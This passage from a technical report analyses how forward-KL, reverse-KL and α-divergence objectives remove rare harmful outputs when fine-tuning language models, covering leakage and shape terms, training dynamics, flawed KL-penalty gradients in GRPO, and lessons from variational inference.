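KL(p₊‖π) = KL(p₊‖π₊) − log(1 − h).

The first term on the right is the shape term and the second is the leakage term. Kim and colleagues prove the same identity, with 1 − h as the acceptance rate, the chance that a sample passes the filter. They also measured both terms in an experiment where Gemma-2B, a small open model, wrote 30-token texts that had to contain the word "amazing". Any text without the word counts as leakage. The terms below are in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

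| Model | Texts with "amazing" | Leakage term | Shape term | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, untrained | 0.23% | 6.07 | 0 | 6.07 |
| Gemma-2B, forced to end on "amazing" if the word is still missing | 100% | 0 | 6.06 | 6.06 |
| Gemma-2B after forward-KL training | 41.6% | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1.51 |

The untrained model and the forced one have nearly the same forward KL, even though the untrained model almost never satisfies the filter and the forced one always does. Forward loss alone therefore doesn't show how much probability a policy leaves on outputs that fail the filter. Training cut the loss by three quarters, but 58% of the texts still lacked the word. Misspecification and the limit of 800,000 training samples may each explain part of that. The filter was also unusually strict. The untrained model passed it once in 435 attempts, whereas most models pass a harm filter most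 of the time.

Kim and colleagues remove the remaining leakage after training by sampling from the trained model until a text passes the filter. This turns π into π₊, so the leakage term disappears but the shape term stays. It takes 2.4 attempts per text on average, compared with 435 for the untrained model. The guarantee depends on the filter, because the method outputs any sampled text that the filter wrongly accepts.

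### Between forward and reverse KL

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extend the split to the α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL to reverse KL. For α between 0 and 1, the divergence is

D_α(π, p) = ( 1 − Σ π(y)^α · p(y)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) ).

It approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. When p is the filtered target, harmful answers add nothing to the sum. Each remaining answer has probability (1 − h) · π₊(y), so a factor of (1 − h)^α comes out of the sum, and rearranging gives

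D_α(π, p₊) = ( 1 − (1 − h)^α ) / ( α(1 − α) ) + (1 − h)^α · D_α(π₊, p₊).

The first term again measures leakage and the second measures shape. As α goes to 0, the leakage term becomes −log(1 − h). As α goes to 1, it grows without limit, roughly as h/(1 − α), while the shape term stays finite. Near α = 1, the reverse end, the divergence therefore ranks policies by how much they leak, and the mix of acceptable answers matters only when two policies leak about equally.

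Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers and a filter that rejects the second. The reference model is nearly uniform, so the filtered target splits its probability equally between answers 1 and 3. The last four columns show each policy's divergence from this target.

| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 (rejected) | Answer 3 | α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
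| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.07 |
| Mild peak | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.32 |
| Sharp peak | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 10.58 |

Under forward KL, the reference model has the lowest divergence of the three, although it gives the rejected answer a third of the time. Its divergence of 0.42 comes entirely from leakage. The mild peak has a leakage term of only 0.11, but its uneven treatment of answers 1 and 3 adds 0.46. At α = 0.5, the mild peak already has a lower divergence than the reference model. At α = 0.99, the two peaked policies nearly tie, because each has a leakage term of about 10 and the difference in their shapes adds little by comparison.

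### The price of harm in each direction

At the forward KL end, the penalty for leaking probability h onto harmful outputs is −log(1 − h). Its slope is 1/(1 − h), or about one nat per unit of h when h is small.

A reverse-KL fit has to aim at the tilted target instead, since the reverse KL to the filtered target is infinite. With a reward of 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for harmful ones, the average reward is 1 − h. Substituting the definition of the tilted target p into the reverse KL gives

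KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖π₀) + h/β + constant.

Here each unit of harmful mass adds a penalty of 1/β nats, on top of its effect on the distance from the reference model. At β = 0.01 that is 100 nats, so cutting the harm from 1% to zero lowers the penalty by 1 nat, compared with 0.01 under forward KL. The penalty for lost diversity comes from KL(π‖π₀) and does not grow as β shrinks. A policy that always gives the same answer y has a divergence of −log π₀(y) for any β, which is 6.9 nats if the reference model gives y one time in a thousand.

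A policy that can take any shape can match the filtered target, which has no leakage and no distortion, but a misspecified policy may have to trade one against the other. Dymetman compares candidate policies for a prompt with three acceptable answers, with reference-model probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two unacceptable ones at 0.25 each. An "even" policy keeps the acceptable answers in their original proportions but leaks 7%. A "peaked" policy leaks only 2% but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The table applies the formulas above to these two policies, omitting the constant in the reverse KL because it is the same for both.

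| | Even policy | Peaked policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mass | 7% | 2% |
| Forward KL to the filtered target | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Reverse KL at β = 0.1, without the constant | 1.14 | 1.42 |
| Reverse KL at β = 0.01, without the constant | 7.44 | 3.22 |

The even policy has lower reverse KL than the peaked policy until β falls to about 0.064, below which the peaked policy's is lower. The even policy has lower forward KL at every β, and this would still be true if it leaked 59% instead of 7%.

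Reverse KL heavily penalizes probability on harmful answers only when the target nearly excludes them. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) examines a related case, in which a student model imitates a teacher it cannot match. Reverse KL tends to make the student less random than the teacher. But in the limit of a completely flat teacher, which has no near-zero regions to avoid, the paper's analysis finds that reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL and makes the student more random. In the paper's experiments with large language models, reverse KL produced no such increase on average. This exception is unlikely to help a reverse-KL fit keep its diversity in safety training, because a filtered target rules some answers out entirely and so is far from flat.

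### What a small forward loss guarantees

The shape term in the forward split cannot be negative. If the forward KL to the filtered target is at most ε, the leakage term is therefore at most ε too, which means that

h ≤ 1 − exp(−ε).

A loss of 0.01 nats guarantees a harmful mass of at most 1%, and a loss of 0.1 nats guarantees at most 9.5%. No better bound is possible from the loss ε alone, because if a policy mixes acceptable answers in exactly the right proportions, all of its loss comes from the probability it puts on harmful ones.

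But ε is the divergence for a whole answer. By the chain rule for KL divergence, it equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts from the target. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which weakens the guarantee to h ≤ 99.3%. The actual harm could be anywhere from zero to that figure. To guarantee at most 1% over the same length, a developer would need an average divergence of about 0.00002 nats per token.

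Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee further. If the average forward KL over a thousand prompts is 0.01 nats, one prompt could have a divergence of 10 nats while the others have none, and the policy could then answer that prompt harmfully almost every time. Developers also usually can't calculate ε from the training loss, because the loss in forward-KL training is a cross-entropy, which equals the divergence plus the target's entropy, and that entropy is rarely known.

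A small reverse KL to the tilted target gives a stronger guarantee. Grouping the answers into harmful and harmless cannot increase the KL divergence, so on the dog prompt a reverse KL of 5 nats limits the harmful mass to about 47% at β = 0.1 and about 5% at β = 0.01. Getting within 5 nats is hard for a misspecified policy when β is small, and may require it to give up most of its acceptable answers.

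*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses forward KL at a single point in a text to bound the error in a model's diversity. It measures repetitiveness as the chance that two samples of the next token match, and the inverse of that chance is the effective number of choices. The relative error in the model's repetitiveness is at most the true effective number of choices times the square root of the forward KL. A divergence of 0.01 nats allows an error of 20% with two effective choices and 100% with ten. So this guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of reasonable continuations grows.

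### A model too simple for its filter

Dymetman tested both directions on a model small enough for exact calculation. Its texts are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The filter accepts the nine whose first and last tokens are the same. The reference model samples each token from random, mildly uneven probabilities that depend on all the earlier tokens, and about 35% of its sequences pass the filter.

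The policy is a bigram model, which conditions only on the previous token. When it generates the last token, it has no access to the first token and so cannot reliably copy it. The policy therefore cannot represent the filtered target.

The best forward-KL fit in this family produces acceptable sequences only about 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. Its forward KL is 1.02 nats. Leakage contributes −log 0.39, or about 0.94 nats, which is roughly 92% of the loss. The shape term contributes only 0.08 nats because the fit closely reproduces the mix of acceptable sequences.

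For the reverse-KL fit, Dymetman trained the policy by gradient ascent on the penalised reward at a range of β values, starting from the reference model each time.

| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

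At small β, nearly every sequence passes the filter, but the policy's entropy falls from about 3.1 to 0.04, while the filtered target's entropy is about 2.0. The forward KL is about 6.3 nats, almost all of it from shape. The policy's total variation distance from the target settles at 0.67, although a search within the bigram family found a policy at 0.37. Across eight random reference models, the average results at β = 0.02 were similar, with 99.6% of sequences acceptable and an entropy of 0.23. The entropy had a spread of 0.27, so some runs probably kept more than one sequence.

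Dymetman attributes the collapse to misspecification combined with the heavy penalty on leakage. A model can easily learn a single acceptable text, because it only has to make one token likely at each position. To match the filtered target, it must get the probabilities right at every point where acceptable texts diverge. As β shrinks, the gain from removing the last leaks outweighs the loss of diversity, and the policies in the family with the least leakage are narrow.

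This explains the collapse only in part. A bigram policy with no leakage can produce at most three of the nine acceptable sequences, because each middle token has to lead to a fixed last token and so must follow a single first token. Misspecification therefore forces a policy that must not leak to drop six sequences, but not the two others that were lost. The sequences 000, 111 and 222 together have about 51% of the filtered target's probability, and a bigram model can produce all three without leakage by choosing a first token and repeating it. The distance of 0.67 implies that 000 alone has about 33%. When β is very small, the reverse KL of a policy that keeps some of the target's sequences in their original proportions is minus the logarithm of their total share. This is 0.67 nats for the three sequences and 1.11 for 000 alone, so keeping all three gives a loss more than 0.4 nats lower.

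The final step, from three sequences to one, thus happened because training failed to find the better policy. The incentive to find it was weak, because the two policies' penalised rewards differ only by β times the difference in their reverse KL. At β = 0.01 that is about 0.004, compared with a full point for an acceptable answer.

Dymetman's control, a policy that sees both earlier tokens, is consistent with this reading. This control is the tiny model from the previous section that collapsed at small β even though it could represent the filtered target. Dymetman attributes the collapse to the strong early push toward acceptable answers, which drives the policy into a narrow region before it can get near the target. A collapsed policy therefore doesn't prove that the model was too simple for its target, because the path taken during training can also cause collapse.

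## Theory: how each method learns from rare harmful outputs

Dymetman's second model collapsed because of the path training took, even though it could represent its target. The probability left on a harmful answer also depends on the path, because real training stops long before it reaches an optimum. Until then, that probability depends on which updates have affected the answer and how strong they were.

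### One update on the dog prompt

The simplest policy to analyse has one adjustable number per answer, called a logit, and a softmax function that turns the logits into probabilities. Training on an answer y with weight w changes the logit of each answer i by

Δz(i) = η · w · ( 1[i = y] − π(i) ),

where η is the learning rate and 1[i = y] equals 1 for the trained answer and 0 for the rest. A positive weight raises y's logit and lowers all the others, the common ones most. A negative weight does the reverse.

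At β = 1, reweighted likelihood gives answer C, the poisoning advice, a weight of 0.39. Each training example of C raises its logit by 0.35η. C's probability still falls, because nine examples in ten are A or B, and each of those lowers C's logit by 0.107η. Averaged over all training examples, C's own appearances raise its logit by 0.035η per example, and the others lower it by 0.096η. The two effects cancel when C's probability has fallen to 3.9%, its share of the tilted target.

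A policy gradient that uses the average reward as its baseline gives C a weight of −0.9, so C's logit falls by 0.81η each time the model samples C. Each sample of A or B gets a weight of +0.1 and lowers C's logit by only 0.01η. The expected fall is 0.09η per sample, and 90% of it comes from samples of C. In general that share is 1 − h, so when harmful outputs are rare, nearly all of the expected fall comes from the few harmful samples.

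The expected fall of 0.09η does not depend on C's negative weight, because a baseline changes the noise in a policy gradient but not its average. Without a baseline, C would get a weight of 0 and A and B a weight of 1, so the model would only imitate its own good answers. With rewards of 0 and 1, a policy gradient therefore has the same expected direction as rejection-sampling fine-tuning on fresh samples from the current policy.

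### A prompt whose only training answer is harmful

Many datasets contain only one answer per prompt. If C is the only answer to the dog prompt, reweighted likelihood has no A or B to raise. The loss is then lowest for a policy that always recommends poison, however small C's weight is. The weight only determines how fast training approaches that policy. With the correct weight, training would approach it so slowly that the effect would be negligible. At β = 0.1, the true normalising constant Z is about 19,800, which gives C a weight of about 1/19,800. Z is that large because it includes the good answers missing from the data.

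VAR, the reweighting method described earlier, estimates Z from the B answers in a training batch:

Ẑ(x) = (1/B) · Σ exp( r(x, y_j)/β ) · π₀(y_j | x).

Du and colleagues use batches of eight, and most of those answers reply to other prompts. A reference model would almost never answer a question about a barking dog with a recipe for soup, so those terms are close to zero. If only the prompt's own answer y contributes, its weight becomes

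exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Ẑ(x) ≈ B / π₀(y | x),

and the reward has cancelled out. The lone poisoning advice would get a weight of 80, while a lone suggestion to talk to the neighbour would get 13.

This is deduced from the formula rather than found by experiment, and it weakens if the batch contains several answers to the same prompt or stock replies that suit any prompt. Du and colleagues compared their estimate with one based on answers sampled separately for each prompt. The two estimates led to almost the same scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, but the training data contained only the highest-rated answer to each prompt, which left few bad answers for the weights to suppress.

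### How fast the harm falls

The rates and times below come from a direct calculation, not published measurements. The calculation assumes a policy with only two answers, a harmful one that it gives with probability h and a harmless one, and training that follows the exact gradient in very small steps.

Plain reward maximisation, with rewards of 1 and 0, lowers the harmful logit at rate h(1 − h) and raises the harmless one equally fast. A forward-KL fit to the filtered target trains only on the harmless answer and moves each logit at rate h. The harmful log-odds, log( h/(1 − h) ), therefore change at these rates:

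- plain reward maximisation: −2h(1 − h)
- forward-KL fit to the filtered target: −2h

The first rate is also a special case of a theorem in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, which covers any number of answers. When h is small, both rates give dh/dt ≈ −2h², so after a long training time t both methods leave a harmful mass of about 1/(2t).

| Fall in harmful mass | Time under plain reward maximisation | Time under the forward-KL fit |
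|---|---|---|
| 99% to 50% | 54 | 2.8 |
| 50% to 10% | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 10% to 1% | 47 | 46 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 452 | 451 |

With both reward maximisation and a forward-KL fit to the filtered target, each tenfold reduction in the probability of harmful outputs takes about ten times as long as the one before. Getting from 10% to one in a million therefore takes about 500,000 units of time, where one unit is a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The forward-KL fit is no faster than reward maximisation, even though its target contains no harmful outputs.

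The large difference in the first row depends on a supply of harmless examples. On the attacker's prompt, a filter on the reference model's answers discards 99 of every 100. If we measure time in generated answers, each used once, the forward-KL fit needs 279 units for the first row and 510 for the second. A policy gradient samples from the improving policy, so harmless answers become easier to find as training goes on. Consistent with this, experiments by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* found that on-policy sampling (training on answers from the current policy) helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the reference model. When the best answers were already likely, supervised methods could do as well.

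Tajwar and colleagues also derive the effect of a single gradient step when the policy can represent its target. If an answer has current probability p(y) and target probability q(y), a forward-KL step changes its logit by η · ( q(y) − p(y) ), and a reverse-KL step changes it by

η · p(y) · ( log( q(y)/p(y) ) + KL(p‖q) ).

They prove that under certain conditions the reverse-KL step shifts more probability, and suggest that this matters when developers stop training early. For rare harmful answers, the advantage is limited. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 100,000 and a target of one in ten billion, and the policy is otherwise close to the target, the reverse-KL step lowers the answer's logit about 12 times as much as the forward-KL step, but still by only about 0.0001η.

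A reward that barely separates good answers from bad slows a policy gradient further. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance under the initial policy. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy slowly, and in some of their experiments a less accurate one with higher variance worked better. In the two-answer case, the variance is h(1 − h), the same factor as in the gradient. It is small when harm is rare, and also on the attacker's prompt, where almost every sample is harmful.

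DPO avoids this slowdown when its dataset contains the harmful answer. It trains on a fixed pair, so the push against the rejected answer weakens only as the gap between the two answers grows, not because that answer has become rare. For the two-answer policy with β = 0.1 and a 10% starting probability of the harmful answer, DPO reduces that probability to less than one in a trillion after 1,000 units of time, compared with about one in 2,000 for the other two methods. The calculation assumes that the harmless answer always wins the comparison and that no third answer exists.

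### What happens to the good answers meanwhile

Reward maximisation and the forward-KL fit remove rare harm at the same speed, but they treat the remaining answers differently. With all three dog answers back in place, A and B have the same reward, and each beats the average by h. The theorem in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* then gives

d/dt log( π(A)/π(B) ) = h · ( π(A) − π(B) ).

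A is already more common than B, so the ratio of A to B keeps growing as long as any probability of harm remains. In a numerical solution from the starting probabilities, A goes from twice as likely as B to about four times as likely when the probability of harm falls to 1%, and ten times when it falls to 0.1%. Under the forward-KL fit to the filtered target, the ratio never exceeds 2.2 and returns to 2.

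When every outcome has the same reward, every answer's advantage is zero, so the expected update is zero. The paper's own equation therefore doesn't support its further claim that collapse follows even in this case. The common good answer gains on the rare one only when some other outputs earn a lower reward. This may help explain why GX-Chen and colleagues usually got only 1 when they trained a model to output 1 or 2. While some outputs still had the wrong format, the more common number would have gained more from each update. The KL penalty pulls the ratio between the two numbers back, but only weakly when β is small.

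The paper's correction divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. The logits then change at rate r(i) − π(i) · Σr, which is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of a forward-KL fit to a target proportional to the rewards. A method that samples from the policy can therefore still cover its target. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled in one region and the corrected version found all four. If the reward is imprecise, however, the correction can preserve harmful outputs. If A and B had rewards of 1 and C had a reward of 0.1 instead of 0, the target would keep 4.8% of its probability on C, the poisoning advice.

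### Answers that training never samples

The smooth curves above describe averages, but a training run uses particular samples. Suppose a run generates 512 answers per step for 200 steps, or 102,400 in all, and one answer in 100,000 contains a certain harmful output. That output will appear about once on average, but there is about a 36% chance that it never appears. For an output that occurs once in a million answers, that chance is 90%.

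A policy gradient gets no specific signal about an output it never samples. In GRPO, if every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the reward produces no update. If one answer in a group of 16 is harmful, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of −3.9 and each of the others +0.26. At 512 answers per step, an output that occurs once in 100,000 answers is therefore sampled about once every 195 steps on average. It gets no specific signal between those samples, then a single strong update against it, whose size depends on the learning rate and on clipping.

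Imitation on filtered samples has the opposite problem. It doesn't require examples of the harmful output, because every good example slightly lowers the logits of all absent answers. But a harmless answer that occurs once in 100,000 samples is also likely to be absent, and with separate logits, its logit falls as fast as the harmful answer's. The data doesn't show whether an answer was filtered out or is missing by chance.

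A run without harmful samples also provides little evidence about very rare harm. If n independent samples contain no instance of an event, its probability is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, a standard bound given in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). For 102,400 samples from a fixed policy, the bound is about one in 34,000. Ruling out smaller rates takes more samples or a method designed to estimate tiny probabilities.

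### How updates spread to similar answers

In a real language model, answers share parameters instead of each having a separate logit, so an update on one answer changes the probability of others, including some that training never samples. Penalising advice on poisoning a cat may well make advice on poisoning a dog less likely too. If so, the 36% above overstates the danger.

Sharing can also have unwanted effects. In the earlier version of the dog example, B ("Get the council to...") and C ("Get some poison...") begin with the same word. Imitating B raises the probability of "Get", which by itself makes C more likely. C becomes less likely overall only if the model also learns to lower the probability of the rest of C after "Get", and by a larger factor than the probability of "Get" rose. A policy gradient that penalises every token of C also penalises "Get", which makes B less likely.

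Tajwar and colleagues observed both effects in real models. When they fine-tuned models on preferred answers alone, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both rose on each of the two datasets, although the training never used the rejected ones. DPO widened the gap between the two probabilities in each case, but it lowered both with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a dataset whose paired answers differed more, DPO made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

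When training makes both answers in a pair less likely, other answers must become more likely. In a toy version of the problem, Tajwar and colleagues found that the probability went to answers outside the training data, which they warn may be good or bad. DPO's very low figure for two answers therefore may not hold for a language model. Making one description of how to poison a dog less likely could make another, absent from the training data, more likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies negative updates, but for reasoning rather than harm.

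Policy gradient training has some protection against this, because if the unlisted answer becomes common, training will sample it and can then penalise it. Reweighted likelihood on a fixed dataset gets no such feedback.

### Whether training changes what a model can produce

Researchers have had a similar debate about whether reinforcement learning can make a model produce correct answers in mathematics and coding that it could not produce before. Strictly, it can't, because the model's support (the set of texts it gives nonzero probability) already includes every possible text. Wu and colleagues therefore use a practical definition of support, in which a question is within a model's reach if at least one of a fixed number of sampled answers is correct.

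Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained at length with a variant of GRPO, with the model it started from, using at least 1,024 samples per question. Both models solved 2,388 questions, the trained model alone solved another 48, and the original alone solved another 175. In every overall comparison they made between a trained model and its original, training lost more solvable questions than it gained, even though the trained models were generally more reliable on a single attempt. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) summarises earlier work with similar findings. ProRL's developers, however, have argued that longer training does extend a model's abilities in areas where the original was weak. Wu and colleagues did find such gains on some puzzles, where the trained model stayed ahead at every sample size they plotted.

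The lost questions must come from the training process rather than the tilted target, apart from some that changed category by chance. With a reward of 0 or 1, exact tilting never makes a correct answer less likely, so the expected pass@k cannot fall for any k, as Wu and colleagues prove. Two possible mechanisms are the uneven growth of common answers described above and interference between questions.

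Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on one mathematics dataset in two ways. With 256 samples per question, supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of solved questions on all six benchmarks, while DAPO, a relative of GRPO, reduced it on four. This fits the usual view of mass-covering and mode-seeking training, but the two methods differ in more than the direction of KL, because supervised fine-tuning can also imitate solutions that the model would hardly ever have sampled.

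For harmful outputs, the 175 losses are encouraging because they show that training can make answers too rare to sample in practice without targeting them. But the 48 gains are a warning that training on a faulty reward that favours some harmful behaviour could make it common, even if it never appeared in thousands of samples from the original model.

### Penalties with the wrong gradient

The analysis so far also assumes that the code follows the gradient of its stated objective, but for the KL penalty it often doesn't. The reverse KL to the reference model is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the policy changes both the value computed for each sample and which samples appear. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that several popular programs account only for the change in value.

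The result depends on the formula for the penalty. If the code differentiates the plain log-ratio, log( π(y)/π₀(y) ), the expected gradient is exactly zero, and the penalty adds noise without holding the policy near the reference model. GRPO's penalty acts as a forward-KL penalty because its entire expected gradient comes from the term π₀(y)/π(y) − 1, which is included only to reduce noise. Half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but differentiating it gives the correct gradient.

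The error matters when harmful answers are rare. Suppose each answer is a single token, β is 0.04, and training has reduced C, the poisoning advice, from 10% to 0.01%. When the model next samples C, the reward contributes a weight of about −1. The intended penalty contributes +0.28, so C continues to fall. GRPO's version contributes β · π₀/π, or +40, and makes C more likely. GRPO's penalty and the reward balance when C is at about 0.4%, which is β times its original probability, as in the forward-KL formula derived earlier.

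For answers of many tokens, implementations usually introduce another error by adding up a penalty for each token and ignoring how early tokens change later penalties. Tang and Munos show that, for GRPO's version of the penalty, the resulting gradient is not that of a forward KL over whole answers either, because the policy, not the reference model, generates the preceding text.

In practice the effect varies. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and found that the correct gradient and GRPO's gave similar rewards at a given distance from the reference model. They suggest that the two directions of KL nearly agree when a policy stays close to its reference. When they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it differed from greatly at the start, GRPO's gradient made little progress. Removing harmful outputs can resemble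 the second case even if the policy as a whole has moved little. For example, cutting C from 10% to 0.01%, with A and B in their original proportions, gives a reverse KL of 0.10 nats but a forward KL of 0.60.

Shah and colleagues tested the four implementations on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Differentiating the plain log-ratio made training unstable at several values of β, and adding GRPO's formula to the reward led to collapse. GRPO's usual version trained stably despite its wrong gradient. Adding the plain log-ratio to the reward, the only version with the correct gradient, gave the best results on both mathematics and science questions outside the training data. The study measured correct answers, so the extra harm that the forward-KL penalty should leave is still only predicted from the formulas.

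## Results from approximate inference on tails and coverage

Statisticians compared forward and reverse KL long before anyone used either to align a language model. In approximate inference, they replace a distribution that is too hard to work with by a simpler one. The original distribution usually describes what a data set implies about some unknown quantities. They pick a family of simpler distributions, such as Gaussians, and look for the member q that is closest to the target p. The family rarely contains p, so it is usually misspecified, and the measure of closeness determines which features q shares with p.

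### The family of α-divergences

Much of the intuition about mass-covering and mode-seeking comes from the account in Minka (2005), *Divergence measures and message passing*. The paper treats six established algorithms as ways of minimising different α-divergences, the family that Kruszewski and colleagues used to separate leakage from shape. Minka numbers the family in the opposite direction, so forward KL is at α = 1 and reverse KL is at α = 0. In Minka's terms, a fit at α = 0 or below avoids false positives, and a fit at α = 1 or above avoids false negatives. Between these values, a fit tends to represent several peaks but leaves out those far from most of the probability.

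Minka's smallest example has two binary variables that must be equal. Both are 0 with probability 1/4, and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation must treat the variables as independent. The forward-KL fit matches each variable's own probabilities, but it puts 3/16 on each of the two unequal pairs, so 3/8 of its probability is on pairs that the target rules out. The reverse-KL fit puts all its probability on (1, 1), which avoids the unequal pairs but gives no probability to (0, 0), which the target allows. The fit is the same for every α from 0 up to 1/2.

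Suppose the allowed pairs stand for "500 mg of drug A" and "5 mg of drug B". The forward-KL fit would then recommend 500 mg of drug B, a hundredfold overdose, in 3/16 of its replies. The target never gives this advice, so the fit introduced the harm. Forward KL rewards only covering the target, which means giving probability to everything the target contains. If the family has no other way to do this, the fit also overshoots as a side effect, giving extra probability to outputs the target excludes or nearly excludes.

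### Two correlated numbers

The standard illustration uses two numbers, x and y, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 for each number and a correlation of 0.9. The approximation is a Gaussian in which x and y are independent and have the same variance v. Leaving out constants, the two divergences are

- forward KL: 1/v + log v
- reverse KL: v/0.19 − log v

The first is smallest at v = 1 and the second at v = 0.19, the variance of x given y (1 − 0.9²). A narrow ellipse along the diagonal holds 95% of the target. The table follows from the Gaussian formulas.

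| | Variance | Outside the target's 95% region | x above 3 | x and y more than 1.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 5% | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| Forward-KL fit | 1 | 46% | 0.13% | 29% |
| Fit at α = 0.5 | 0.44 | 25% | 3 in a million | 11% |
| Reverse-KL fit | 0.19 | 8% | 3 in a trillion | 1.5% |

The region that holds 95% of the reverse-KL fit leaves out 46% of the target, compared with 8% for the forward-KL fit. What this implies about harm depends on which outcomes are harmful. If they are the cases with x above 3, the forward-KL fit keeps exactly the target's share of them and the reverse-KL fit removes nearly all. This is the covering that people usually fear from mass-covering training. If they are the cases in which x and y disagree, both fits overshoot the target's share of 0.08%. The forward-KL fit raises it to 29%, and the reverse-KL fit raises it nearly twentyfold.

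Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that this ordering holds for every correlated Gaussian target and independent Gaussian fit, with the fitted variances growing as the divergence moves from reverse KL to forward KL. They also prove that an independent approximation can match at most one of three measures of spread: the variances, the precisions (the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix), or the generalised variance, which for Gaussians determines the entropy. Forward KL matches the variances, reverse KL matches the precisions, and some α-divergence between them matches the entropy. In the example, α = 0.5 matches the entropy, but a quarter of that fit's probability still lies outside the target's 95% region, so a fit can have the same entropy as its target and still put much of its probability in the wrong places.

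### Two separate peaks

Results differ when the target has separate peaks. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) describes a target with 80% of its probability in a narrow peak at 0 and 20% in an equally narrow peak at 3. If each peak has a standard deviation of 0.2, the single Gaussian that best fits the target under forward KL has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 1.22.

| | Near 0 (within 0.6) | In the gap (0.6 to 2.4) | Near 3 (within 0.6) | Elsewhere |
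|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Forward-KL fit | 34% | 43% | 6% | 17% |
| Reverse-KL fit | 99.7% | 0.1% | practically 0 | 0.1% |

If the small peak is harmful, the forward-KL fit gives harmful outcomes less than a third of the probability they have in the target, because it spreads so much probability elsewhere. If the harmful outcomes lie in the gap, the fit raises their probability from about 1 in 700 to almost 1 in 2. The reverse-KL fit avoids both problems if it settles on the large peak. But the small peak is also a local optimum, with a reverse KL of 1.61 nats compared with 0.22 for the large peak, and training that starts close to it can stay there. If the small peak is harmful, almost all of the fit's probability would then be on harmful outcomes.

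An approximation with the wrong shape can still give a good estimate of how much probability lies in a large region. Minka generated 210 random mixtures of two Gaussians, fitted a single Gaussian to each at various values of α, and compared the probability each fit placed above zero with the true value. Forward KL had the smallest average error. Divergences closer to reverse KL did worse because they tended to put all the probability on one side. Forward KL may therefore give the more accurate total for a broad category of harm that takes up a large part of the target.

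### Diagnosing poor tails

Yao and colleagues developed a test for whether a fit is good enough to use. It draws samples from the fit q and computes the ratio p/q for each, where p is the target. If q gives too little probability to part of the target, a few samples have enormous ratios. The test fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, to the largest ratios and reports its shape parameter, k̂. The fit is good if k̂ is below 0.5 and usable if it is between 0.5 and 0.7. Above 0.7, the user should distrust the fit. The 0.7 threshold comes from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015).

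They tried the test on reverse-KL fits with independent Gaussians. In a regression with 100 coefficients and 10,000 data points, k̂ was 0.61 when the optimiser ran until it had nearly stopped improving, but 4.4 under the software's default stopping rule. A high k̂ can therefore come from stopping early as well as from using a family that is too simple. On a cancer data set with 7,129 measurements for each of 72 patients, k̂ was 9.8, and the fit missed one of the two peaks in a parameter's distribution. In a model of treatment effects in eight schools, k̂ was 1.00, and the fit overestimated the spread of all eight effects, so reverse KL doesn't always make a distribution too narrow. Rewriting the model in variables that made its shape easier for a Gaussian to match lowered k̂ to 0.64.

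The test has an important gap for safety, because the ratio p/q is small wherever q overshoots, so overshooting doesn't show up among the largest ratios. With unlimited samples, its value for the correlated example is 0.47 for the forward-KL fit and 0.90 for the reverse-KL fit, by a calculation from Yao and colleagues' definition. The test would therefore pass the forward-KL fit, which has 46% of its probability outside the target's main region, and reject the reverse-KL fit, which has 8% there. The test can also miss a lack of coverage. In the two-peak example, a fit to one peak never samples the other, so every ratio is the same and k is 0.

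Later users of k̂ have had mixed results. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) did not find k̂ effective for judging its estimates of the distances to exploding stars. It also cites earlier evidence that the test performs worse as the number of parameters grows.

### More dimensions

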